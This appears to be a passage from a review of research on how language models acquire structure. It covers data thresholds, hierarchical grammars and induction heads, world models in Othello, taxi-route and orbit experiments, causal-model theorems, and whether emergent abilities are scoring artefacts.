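There are EK possible links, so the threshold is at √(EK) links. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,025 links, or less than 2 per cent of the 243,000 pairs that the text can contain. The share of connected nodes rises continuously from this threshold, where its slope changes abruptly. This fits the change of slope in the third stage better than a jump would.

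If the number of pairs seen is proportional to the number of training steps, quadrupling the number of properties should double the steps before the transition. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, K, and kept the entities fixed. The model learned grammar and the relative constraints at the same point in training whatever the value of K, which is a useful control. The descriptive transition came later when K was larger. After they divided the number of steps by √K, the transitions lined up, both for descriptive accuracy and for the probability the model gave to suitable descriptive words.

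This result supports the threshold account, because the theory links the transition to a property of the data. But the experiment tested how the transition moves, and the transition comes later than the simplest reading of the theory predicts. At even one new pair per step, the model would have passed 4,025 pairs well before step 10,000. It may need to see a pair several times before that pair counts toward the threshold. The main comparison also held the number of entities fixed, so it didn't test how the transition depends on that number.

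The point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with K to the power 3/2, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold instead of the predicted twofold. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive accuracy stayed at 1/2. They did not explain the difference, but suspect that learning the procedure for unscrambling interacts with the complexity of the language. A theory that correctly predicts when a model learns a structure may therefore not predict when the model can use it for a task.

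This transition appeared as the amount of text varied, with no increase in model size. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) found a transition in randomly generated sentences themselves, without any trained model.

### Removing the hierarchy

The percolation experiment changes the size of a vocabulary. Removing structure from the training text tests more directly whether that structure causes structure in a model. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) did this in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* to explain three things that researchers often find inside language models.

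Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model reaches "Ms" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of "Okafor". The circuit usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer records which token came before each one, and a head in the second uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Ms" and copy it. The circuit also works on names that were not in the model's training data.

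Function vectors are more abstract. When a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", a small set of attention heads can produce a pattern of activity, the function vector, that represents the task of giving the opposite. Researchers can make the model perform the same task on another prompt by inserting this pattern into its activity.

When researchers switch off one component of a model, later components sometimes compensate, so the output changes less than expected. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

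Rohweder and colleagues trace all three to text with hidden structure at more than one level. A document might have an overall subject, for example, and each paragraph a narrower topic that depends on it. Both affect the next word. If the paragraphs are independent once the subject is known, their evidence about the subject adds up in logarithms:

log p(subject | text) = log p(subject) + e₁ + e₂ + … − log p(text)

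where e₁ is the evidence from the first paragraph, and so on. A model that predicts well has to find and combine evidence from distant parts of the text. Searching the earlier text is what induction heads do, and the combined estimate of the subject plays the role of a function vector. Several components may specialise in different pieces of evidence about the same subject, so the others can still supply it if one is missing.

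In their most controlled experiment, Rohweder and colleagues divided each sequence into segments. One hidden variable applied to the whole sequence and influenced a second hidden variable in each segment. Most tokens depended only on the segment's variable, but one token at the end of each segment depended on both. To predict that token well, the model had to use evidence from the other segments.

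The flat version kept the same vocabulary, segments and surface statistics, but removed the variable for the whole sequence. The final token of each segment was drawn from probabilities averaged over that variable's possible values, so the other segments no longer helped predict it. Two identical transformers were trained, one on each version. The one trained on the hierarchical data showed all three phenomena significantly more strongly.

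A larger experiment used models with 17 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text. One model was trained on documents that a grammar built out of sections and paragraphs, and the other on n-gram data, in which each word depends only on the few words before it. Induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect all appeared in the model trained on the grammar, and their scores jumped from near zero to near their maximum. They did not emerge in the same way in the n-gram model, although the two models' loss curves were broadly comparable. All three also appeared across the checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters trained on natural language.

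The segment experiment is better evidence that hierarchy was the cause than the comparison between the grammar and the n-gram data, which differ in many other ways, such as how far back a useful clue can be. The match with OLMo-1B doesn't show that hierarchy had the same effect there, because nobody retrained that model on text with the hierarchy removed. Rohweder and colleagues also say that hierarchy is sufficient for these phenomena but not necessary, and they cite earlier work in which induction heads formed on data from Markov processes, which have no such hierarchy.

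The mathematical explanation is weaker than the experiments. The theorem about the Hydra effect concludes that switching off one specialised component leaves support for the correct token at least as strong on average. It assumes that each extra piece of evidence adds less support than the last. But if this decline is slight, every component can still help, and switching one off would weaken support for the correct token, so the theorem seems to need a further condition.

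If hierarchical text produces redundant components, that would help explain why deleting a representation that a real model uses can do little damage.

### How much text each level needs

Neither experiment shows how the amount of text needed should increase with the depth of the structure. To calculate this, *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of very regular grammars. Every tree has the same shape, with L levels. Each symbol expands into s symbols on the level below, in one of m equally likely ways, and no two symbols share an expansion. The m expansions of a symbol are synonyms, since replacing one with another leaves every symbol above them unchanged.

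The first task was to name the symbol at the top of the tree from the tokens at the bottom. Deep networks needed about c·m^L examples, where c is the number of possible top symbols, m is the number of synonyms per symbol and L is the number of levels. With eight top symbols, eight synonyms, three levels and two branches at each split, that is about 4,096 of the nearly 17 million possible sequences. Networks with only two layers needed a substantial fraction of all possible sequences. The deep networks succeeded at the point where swapping synonyms stopped affecting their internal activity, which happened for all levels of the tree at the same time.

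When the task is to predict a token from the ones before it, the levels appear one at a time. In Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, the number of examples needed for level k, counting from the bottom, is roughly

v·m^(2k−1)

where v is the number of symbols on each level. The next table uses the grammar from one of their experiments, with 32 symbols, eight synonyms and two branches, and adds a fourth level. It leaves out a constant factor of 4/3 from the second column.

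| Level | Examples needed to learn it | Different sequences it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 tokens) | 256 | 256 |
| 2 (4 tokens) | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 3 (8 tokens) | 1 million | 67 million |
| 4 (16 tokens) | 67 million | 1,100 trillion |

Each level takes 64 times as many examples to learn as the one below, because the last token's correlation with earlier tokens gets weaker as their common ancestor in the tree gets higher. Going up one level adds a random choice among eight expansions on each of the two branches, which makes the correlation eight times weaker. The noise in a correlation measured from P examples shrinks as 1/√P, so detecting a signal eight times weaker takes 8² = 64 times as many examples.

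The last column shows roughly how many examples a model would need if it learned by counting whole sequences. It can learn from fewer by finding synonyms. If two pairs of tokens are expansions of the same hidden symbol, they have the same correlations with the token to be predicted. The model can treat these pairs as a single symbol, and then look for correlations between the new symbols. Without such abstract representations, a predictor would need far more examples than it has, which is the clearest reason so far for it to form them.

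Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on such data, and the loss fell in steps, at close to the predicted amounts of training data. When they let a transformer see only the last few tokens, its loss stopped falling at the step for the level matching that number of tokens.

To examine internal activity, they used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens in successive layers, on a grammar with four levels. They altered each input by swapping a group of tokens for a synonym, or by replacing the hidden symbol above the group with a different one. In networks trained on less than the predicted amount of data, both changes affected activity about equally. With more data, swapping synonyms had almost no effect, while replacing the hidden symbol still did. The activity was now insensitive to wording, which is half of what an abstract representation requires. By this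 measure, the networks trained on too little data did not have a noisier version of the deeper representation, so the result counts against the error-reduction account for this artificial language.

With enough levels, the steps add up to a smooth power law, as the quanta of Michaud and colleagues do in the accumulation account. But in their theory, networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first. In the random hierarchy model, the expansions are equally likely at every level, and networks still learn the deeper levels later because those levels leave weaker traces in the text.

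Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that ordinary training follows this strategy. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) gives conditions under which a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such a hierarchy efficiently, but language models train all their layers together. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on this data. Convolutional networks apply the same operation at every position, as the grammar does, which gives them access to stronger correlations.

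### From invented trees to real text

English doesn't fit most of the assumptions of the random hierarchy model. Its sentences have trees of different shapes, some expansions are much more common than others, and some sentences, such as "I saw the man with the telescope", have two possible trees. Cagnetta and Wyart also note that context-free rules describe most of the syntax of natural languages, but not all of it.

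One part of the theory can still be tested on real text. If distant correlations are weaker, a model should need more text to use a longer context. Cagnetta and Wyart found this pattern in character-level transformers trained on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell in proportion to distance to the power −1.4. The usable context should then grow as the amount of training text to the power 1/2.8, so doubling the context should take about seven times as much text.

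The 2026 study of scaling laws by Cagnetta and colleagues repeated the test with tokens instead of characters. Its measurements imply that doubling the usable context takes between three and four times as much text, both for simple children's stories and for Wikipedia. After the researchers rescaled the results by the measured statistics, the loss curves for different context lengths fell roughly onto a single curve. However, the usable context ranged from a few tokens to a few tens of tokens, far less than current models read. The result also concerns how far back a model can use text, and doesn't establish that the model groups that text into hidden symbols.

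Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, built a tree-shaped predictor and trained it on real text. It merges neighbouring tokens level by level and learns its own hidden features. On the children's stories, it predicted the next token about as well as the best estimate of what is possible, but only for contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better. Das and colleagues say this could be because they have not yet found the best way to train their model. So far, a tree has described phrases and short sentences well, but whether it can describe a whole story is uncertain.

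Hierarchy in the text also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a flat explanation. Neither transformers nor older recurrent networks consistently learned the hierarchical one. This agrees with the prediction account, because the models could fit the data without the hierarchy. Rohweder's flat data removes the need for hierarchy, while the random hierarchy model makes a flat solution extremely inefficient. Much of English probably lies between these extremes, with shortcuts that work most of the time.

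These experiments provide even less evidence about the effect of the number of parameters. Lubana and colleagues tracked their model as it trained on more text. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues widened their networks until extra width no longer improved accuracy, so that only the amount of data would limit performance. Their two-layer networks failed where deeper ones succeeded, but that gives no reason to expect more abstraction from enlarging a network that is already deep enough. Researchers could test what extra parameters contribute by training networks of several widths, all too narrow to learn the whole grammar, on the same text and comparing which levels of the grammar each one learns.

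## Games, maps and causes: does predicting sequences produce a world model?

Grammar is a structure within text, but text also depends on the things it describes. A chess commentator, for example, can't correctly report a move that the position doesn't allow. Researchers can reproduce this dependence by having a program play a game or drive through a city, recording only the moves, and training a model to predict them. The program keeps track of the true state, so researchers can check whether the trained model has a world model, which is an internal representation of the state and of the rules that change it. If the prediction account is right, a good enough predictor should have a world model.

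### A board that the model never sees

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, four of which start with discs on them. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who currently holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it was given neither the rules nor any information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, one version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The error rate was 5.17 per cent for a version trained on championship games and 93 per cent for an untrained network.

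To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unseen games was only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer of the network, not much better than on an untrained network. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The same probes were wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so they weren't computing the board by themselves.

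Li and colleagues also adjusted the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both missing and illegal moves, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. The model could hardly have predicted the moves on those boards so accurately by recalling similar positions from training.

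### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the complex probes were unnecessary. When they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, a linear probe could read almost the whole board.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
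| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them. The two-layer probe could combine them, so it was converting the model's labels, which mark whose disc it is relative to the player about to move, into the researchers' labels of black and white.

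The model's encoding suits its task better. Whether a move is legal depends on whose discs surround whose, and the rule is the same for both players, so the model can use one set of computations for both black and white.

Nanda and colleagues could also change the owner of a disc by adding a single direction to the activity. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. The evidence for the representation therefore comes from both probing and intervention.

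*How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a recheck of the probes, gives a reason to prefer the relative code. It compares each probe with a baseline that uses where players placed their discs but ignores later colour changes. The reported figures put this baseline at about 80 per cent. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74 per cent, so placement alone could explain its accuracy. The two-layer probe scored 89 per cent, less than halfway from the baseline to a perfect score. These probes had less training data than the original ones, so the scores are lower bounds.

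The finding extends beyond one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Even so, the model doesn't always use the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, all the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Altering the board representation in these positions still changed the predictions correctly, which suggests that the model has both a board representation and some shortcuts.

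### A city with impossible streets

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions. The paper proves that a model has recovered the underlying rules if its next-token predictions are always exactly right about what is legal, but a model that is nearly always right may be far from recovering them.

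They proposed two stricter tests and applied them to routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east".

The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both, since the earlier turns no longer matter. The distinction test takes two different situations and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. A model counts as allowing a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 per cent.

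One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

| | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: differences found that are real | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
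| Distinction: real differences found | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The first two rows suggest that all three models have learned the city's layout, but none scores well on compression, where a true map would score 1. A probe can usually find the current intersection, but the model often treats two routes to that intersection differently.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors to routes from the real map at the model's error rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors can't explain the strange streets.

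The faults matter when a driver has to leave the planned route. Without detours, the shortest-route model produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when 1 per cent of its turns were replaced with random legal ones, and to 8 per cent when 10 per cent were replaced. The random-walk model still succeeded 74 per cent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

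One of the scores would penalize the shortest-route model even if it predicted shortest routes perfectly. The model would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would miss many real differences between situations. It would still pass the compression test, because the shortest route onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

The random-walk model also had more training text, 4.7 billion tokens against 1.7 billion for the altered-length model and 120 million for the shortest-route model. The kind of text probably matters too, because Othello shows the same pattern. The model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as detours began. Experts and taxi drivers with a destination visit only some of the possible situations, and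 a model can predict their moves fairly well by learning their habits, which it can't do with random moves. This supports the prediction account, but it also means a low loss on purposeful behaviour is weak evidence of a world model.

### Right orbits, wrong forces

A model may also predict well by learning a different structure from the one researchers look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force behind them:

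F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To find out which the model was closer to, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on small datasets whose answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that already represented these quantities should extend the answers correctly to new orbits, but this model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

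They also trained it to output the force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

That comparison somewhat favors Newton, because the comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the transformer had to infer it from positions. That is hard for a light planet, whose orbit barely depends on its own mass, even though the force on it is proportional to that mass. The best clue would be the sun's wobble, but for a planet like Jupiter that is about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and the transformer received positions in steps about three times as large. Not having the mass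 can't fully explain the transformer's poor force predictions, though. They were also poor for planets in our own solar system, and a planet's mass doesn't change as it orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model's input represented coordinates. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and gave each step its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear estimate of position from these tokens still captured only about 86 per cent of the variation, too little for calculating distances well.

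Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100 positions, linear probes accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions but only about 90 per cent of the variation in the forces. With two positions, the probes recovered the forces better than the ellipse's dimensions, accounting for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the forces.

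The models with the longer history also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the models with Kepler's description had lower loss, even though Newton's is deeper. An ellipse is still an abstraction, since a few numbers describe each orbit in the data, but it wouldn't help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine. Liu and colleagues identified the two descriptions only with probes, so they haven't shown that the models rely on the quantities the probes found.

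### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues repeated their test of generalisation on Othello, giving each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. A model with a good representation of the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an identical untrained network scored 0.708. The trained transformer was worse at separating different boards, scoring 0.624 against the untrained network's 0.843.

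The models' mistakes had a pattern that helps reconcile this result with the earlier probes and interventions. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to output the board, the models often got it wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move, and tended to group together positions with the same legal moves.

An experiment on the training process explains how both results can be true. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated three ways in which training can produce a feature:

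- The feature helps predict the next token.
- Later positions use the feature through attention, so it helps predict later tokens.
- The model uses the same parameters at every position, so a circuit that is useful at one point in a game also runs at points where it isn't.

The first influence was clearly positive for squares that affect the next legal moves. For the rest of the board it was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences were positive. Training therefore produces a representation of the whole board, and probes read the squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than the rest.

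Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories. Blocking the second influence raised the loss by about 30 per cent, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before. Simple syntax seems to help predict the very next word. If a fact about a story matters only several sentences later, the model has to form a representation of it by a less direct route, which may be one reason such facts are harder to learn.

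### What an adaptable agent must know

A model of causes has to predict what happens when somebody changes something, as well as what usually occurs together. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and that 180 of those 200 have a fever, as do 80 of the 800 uninfected patients. Among the 740 patients with no fever, only 20 are infected, or 2.7 per cent. These records are consistent with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. The difference matters if every patient is given a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, 20 per cent of the patients will still be infected, but if fever causes infection, the figure will fall to 2.7 per cent.

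Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned the causes. Here an agent is anything that makes a decision to achieve a good score. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the score depends. Diagnosing a patient meets this condition, but treating one doesn't.
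- The best decision depends on the conditions, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to any variable, including random mixtures of changes. It knows which change has occurred.

For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the score can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides perfectly. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

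The proof works by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose that decision 1 is better than decision 2 by an amount a after one change, and worse by b after another. If the first change occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, a perfect agent switches decisions when

q·a = (1 − q)·b

A switch at q = 0.25 means that a is three times b. Enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model.

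Prediction counts as a decision here, so in principle the theorem could apply to a language model. But the model's loss would have to stay close to the minimum after every such change to the world behind the text. Next-token training rewards good predictions on text like the training text, and in the original hospital's records 2.7 per cent is the right answer. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent that needs causal knowledge won't necessarily get it from training. If the training data fit several sets of causes, the agent can't learn which is correct.

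The 2025 extension concerns agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gave such an agent choices between sequences of up to n goals. Each choice reveals which sequence is more likely to succeed, and therefore something about how the environment responds to actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the estimate of P is at most

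√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

where d is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 1/2 and d is 0.1, the limit is 0.24 for 11 goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. This does not rule out world models in next-token predictors, since a language model's output is already a model of how text continues. But the 2025 theorem cannot establish that a language model also models the patients, boards or streets that the text describes, because these are hidden from it and the theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe completely.

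Systems that carry out long tasks come closer than base models to meeting the theorem's conditions, but some of their world model may come from reinforcement learning.

### Can reading teach causes?

Some critics argue that a system trained only on recorded data can never reliably tell causation from correlation. They call the resulting mistakes causal confusion. More text wouldn't help if it only contained more of the same correlations, just as records from ten more hospitals wouldn't reveal whether fever causes infection.

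The usual reply is that text contains more than passive observations. For example, a report of a randomized drug trial describes what happened after doctors deliberately changed something. Textbooks also state causes outright. Most people learned that the moon raises tides and that smoking causes cancer by reading or hearing it, without running the experiments themselves.

The critics answer that people have spent years experimenting before they learn from books. Small children drop things, push things and test their parents' limits, and perhaps a reader needs that experience to understand what a cause is. But the experience helps most with simple physics. Adults still draw false conclusions about how three or four uncertain factors affect one another, and statisticians took centuries to work out good methods for such cases.

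The reply shows that text can contain the necessary information, as it does for a drug that researchers have tested and written about. A model would also lower its loss by learning the effects of drugs, because that would help it predict the results section of a report. It is less certain whether a model learns something from such reports that it can use on a new case, or learns to write convincingly about causes without reasoning about them. The failures on taxi routes and orbits don't settle this, because those models had no equivalent of a textbook, such as a description of Manhattan for the taxi model.

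### Few tests vary the size of the model

Very little of this evidence bears on whether larger models have better world models. Researchers usually pick one size and vary the data or the test. *MetaOthello* (2026), for example, trains models on several variants of the game, but every model has eight layers and the same width. Yuan and Søgaard compare seven models, but these differ in design as well as size.

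The partial comparisons don't suggest that a model must be large before these representations appear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work found linear representations of the board in models with one layer and one attention head, and that these representations became stronger in deeper models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, widening the network improved its map of positions only up to a width of about 8. With 7,000 steps per coordinate, increasing the width from 32 to 768 brought little or no improvement, while cutting the steps to 128 helped dramatically. More training data also helped.

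Vafa and colleagues trained models with 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on each kind of taxi route, but for each kind they reported only the model that predicted new routes better. This was the smaller model for shortest routes and the larger model for the other two kinds. In the table, the compression score of 0.10 therefore comes from the smaller model and the score of 0.05 from the larger one, which also trained on different routes.

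In a closer comparison from the same study, Vafa and colleagues took models already trained on ordinary text and prompted them to solve logic puzzles about who sits where, without training them further.

| | Puzzles solved | Compression | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion parameters | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
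| Qwen 1.5, 110 billion parameters | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The larger Llama model was much better at telling different situations apart, but its gain on compression could be due to chance. For Qwen it was the other way round. The larger models solved nearly all the puzzles but often treated two descriptions of the same seating differently. Two pairs of models, both old by 2026 standards, can't establish a trend. Like benchmark scores, these results also can't rule out the error-reduction account.

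## Do grammar and other abilities arrive suddenly in real language models?

Few researchers have compared world models across model sizes, but many have compared test scores. Others have tracked grammar and a few other abilities across training checkpoints. Both kinds of study report sudden improvements, but a sudden improvement during training is not evidence that the ability appears suddenly as models get larger, because it can appear suddenly in every model that trains for long enough, even a small one.

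### Jumps between model sizes

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of jumps in performance from published results. The table gives the smallest model in each family that scored clearly above chance.

| Test | Family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| The same kind of arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion |
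| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 to do similar arithmetic, so there is no single size at which models learn it. Wei and colleagues accept this and say that better training text might lower the size at which an ability appears.

Failure at one model size has also been a poor predictor of failure at larger sizes. GPT-3 couldn't compare word meanings, and its developers suggested that its design or training task might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

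### How scoring can create a jump

Some tests require a long answer and give credit only if every part of it is right. The pseudonymous writer janus worked out what this does to scores in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 draft. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with a probability of

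0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or 0.003 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

janus offered this as a reason to expect sudden changes in what people can use models for. nostalgebraist replied that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly with model size. One reason is that an odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph. Another is that even small models choose an acceptable next word nearly every time. A jump therefore requires a task with many critical steps, and a set of models whose accuracy per step passes through the right range.

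Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used the same arithmetic to challenge the reported jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the answer has L tokens, its chance of a perfect answer is about p^L, but its average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped between model sizes, but the number of tokens that needed changing in the same answers fell steadily as the models got larger.

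More test questions also helped, because a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1 per cent from zero. With a larger test, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. The spacing of the models matters too. The four available versions had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any gradual improvement over the 26-fold increase between the last two would look like a jump.

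Multiple-choice tests can make gradual improvement look sudden for a different reason. They give credit only when the correct answer is the model's first choice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a smaller model gives the correct one a probability p of 0.45, while a larger model gives it 0.55. The score on that question goes from 0 to 1, but the squared error, (1 − p)², falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using squared error, the jumps disappeared.

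They also found that over 92 per cent of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring methods, multiple choice and exact match. This would be unsurprising if most of the tests used those methods. The rescored LaMDA answers are better evidence, because only the scoring changed.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that this doesn't explain why the scores rise when they do, or predict the model size at which they will rise.

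Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error all started to improve when the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. This fits the prediction account, which ties abilities to loss. But the sudden gain may come from learning the format of the exam, because a model has to know that the answer should be one of the listed letters before its knowledge of history or law can affect its score.

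### The list of presidents

nostalgebraist looked for knowledge that a model's first answer doesn't reveal. An OpenAI paper had reported that models with about 100 million parameters thought every US president was George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to understand the order of the presidents. nostalgebraist gave four sizes of GPT-2 a list of all the presidents with their dates in office, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the first token of each new name.

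The smaller models gave low probabilities to every name, including the right one. But when nostalgebraist ranked their predictions, the right answer was often in the top ten. If we score only the first choice, the ability seems absent until it suddenly appears. The ranking shows a partial ability that could improve gradually.

The test is weaker evidence that the small models had learned the order. The first token of a name is usually the first name, and half of the first twelve presidents were called James or John, so a model that only predicted common English first names would often have the right one in its top ten. The prompt also gave a list, while OpenAI's asked questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the test supports a modest version of the error-reduction account, in which a larger model gives more probability to an answer that a smaller one already ranked among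 its most likely.

### What smooth scores can hide

Schaeffer and colleagues examined what models produce but not how they produce it. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of the digits in a set of sums right by recalling memorised sums, and a slightly larger one gets 82 per cent right by carrying. The score per digit barely changes, although the method is different. Scores can therefore rise smoothly with model size even if the model's internal method changes abruptly.

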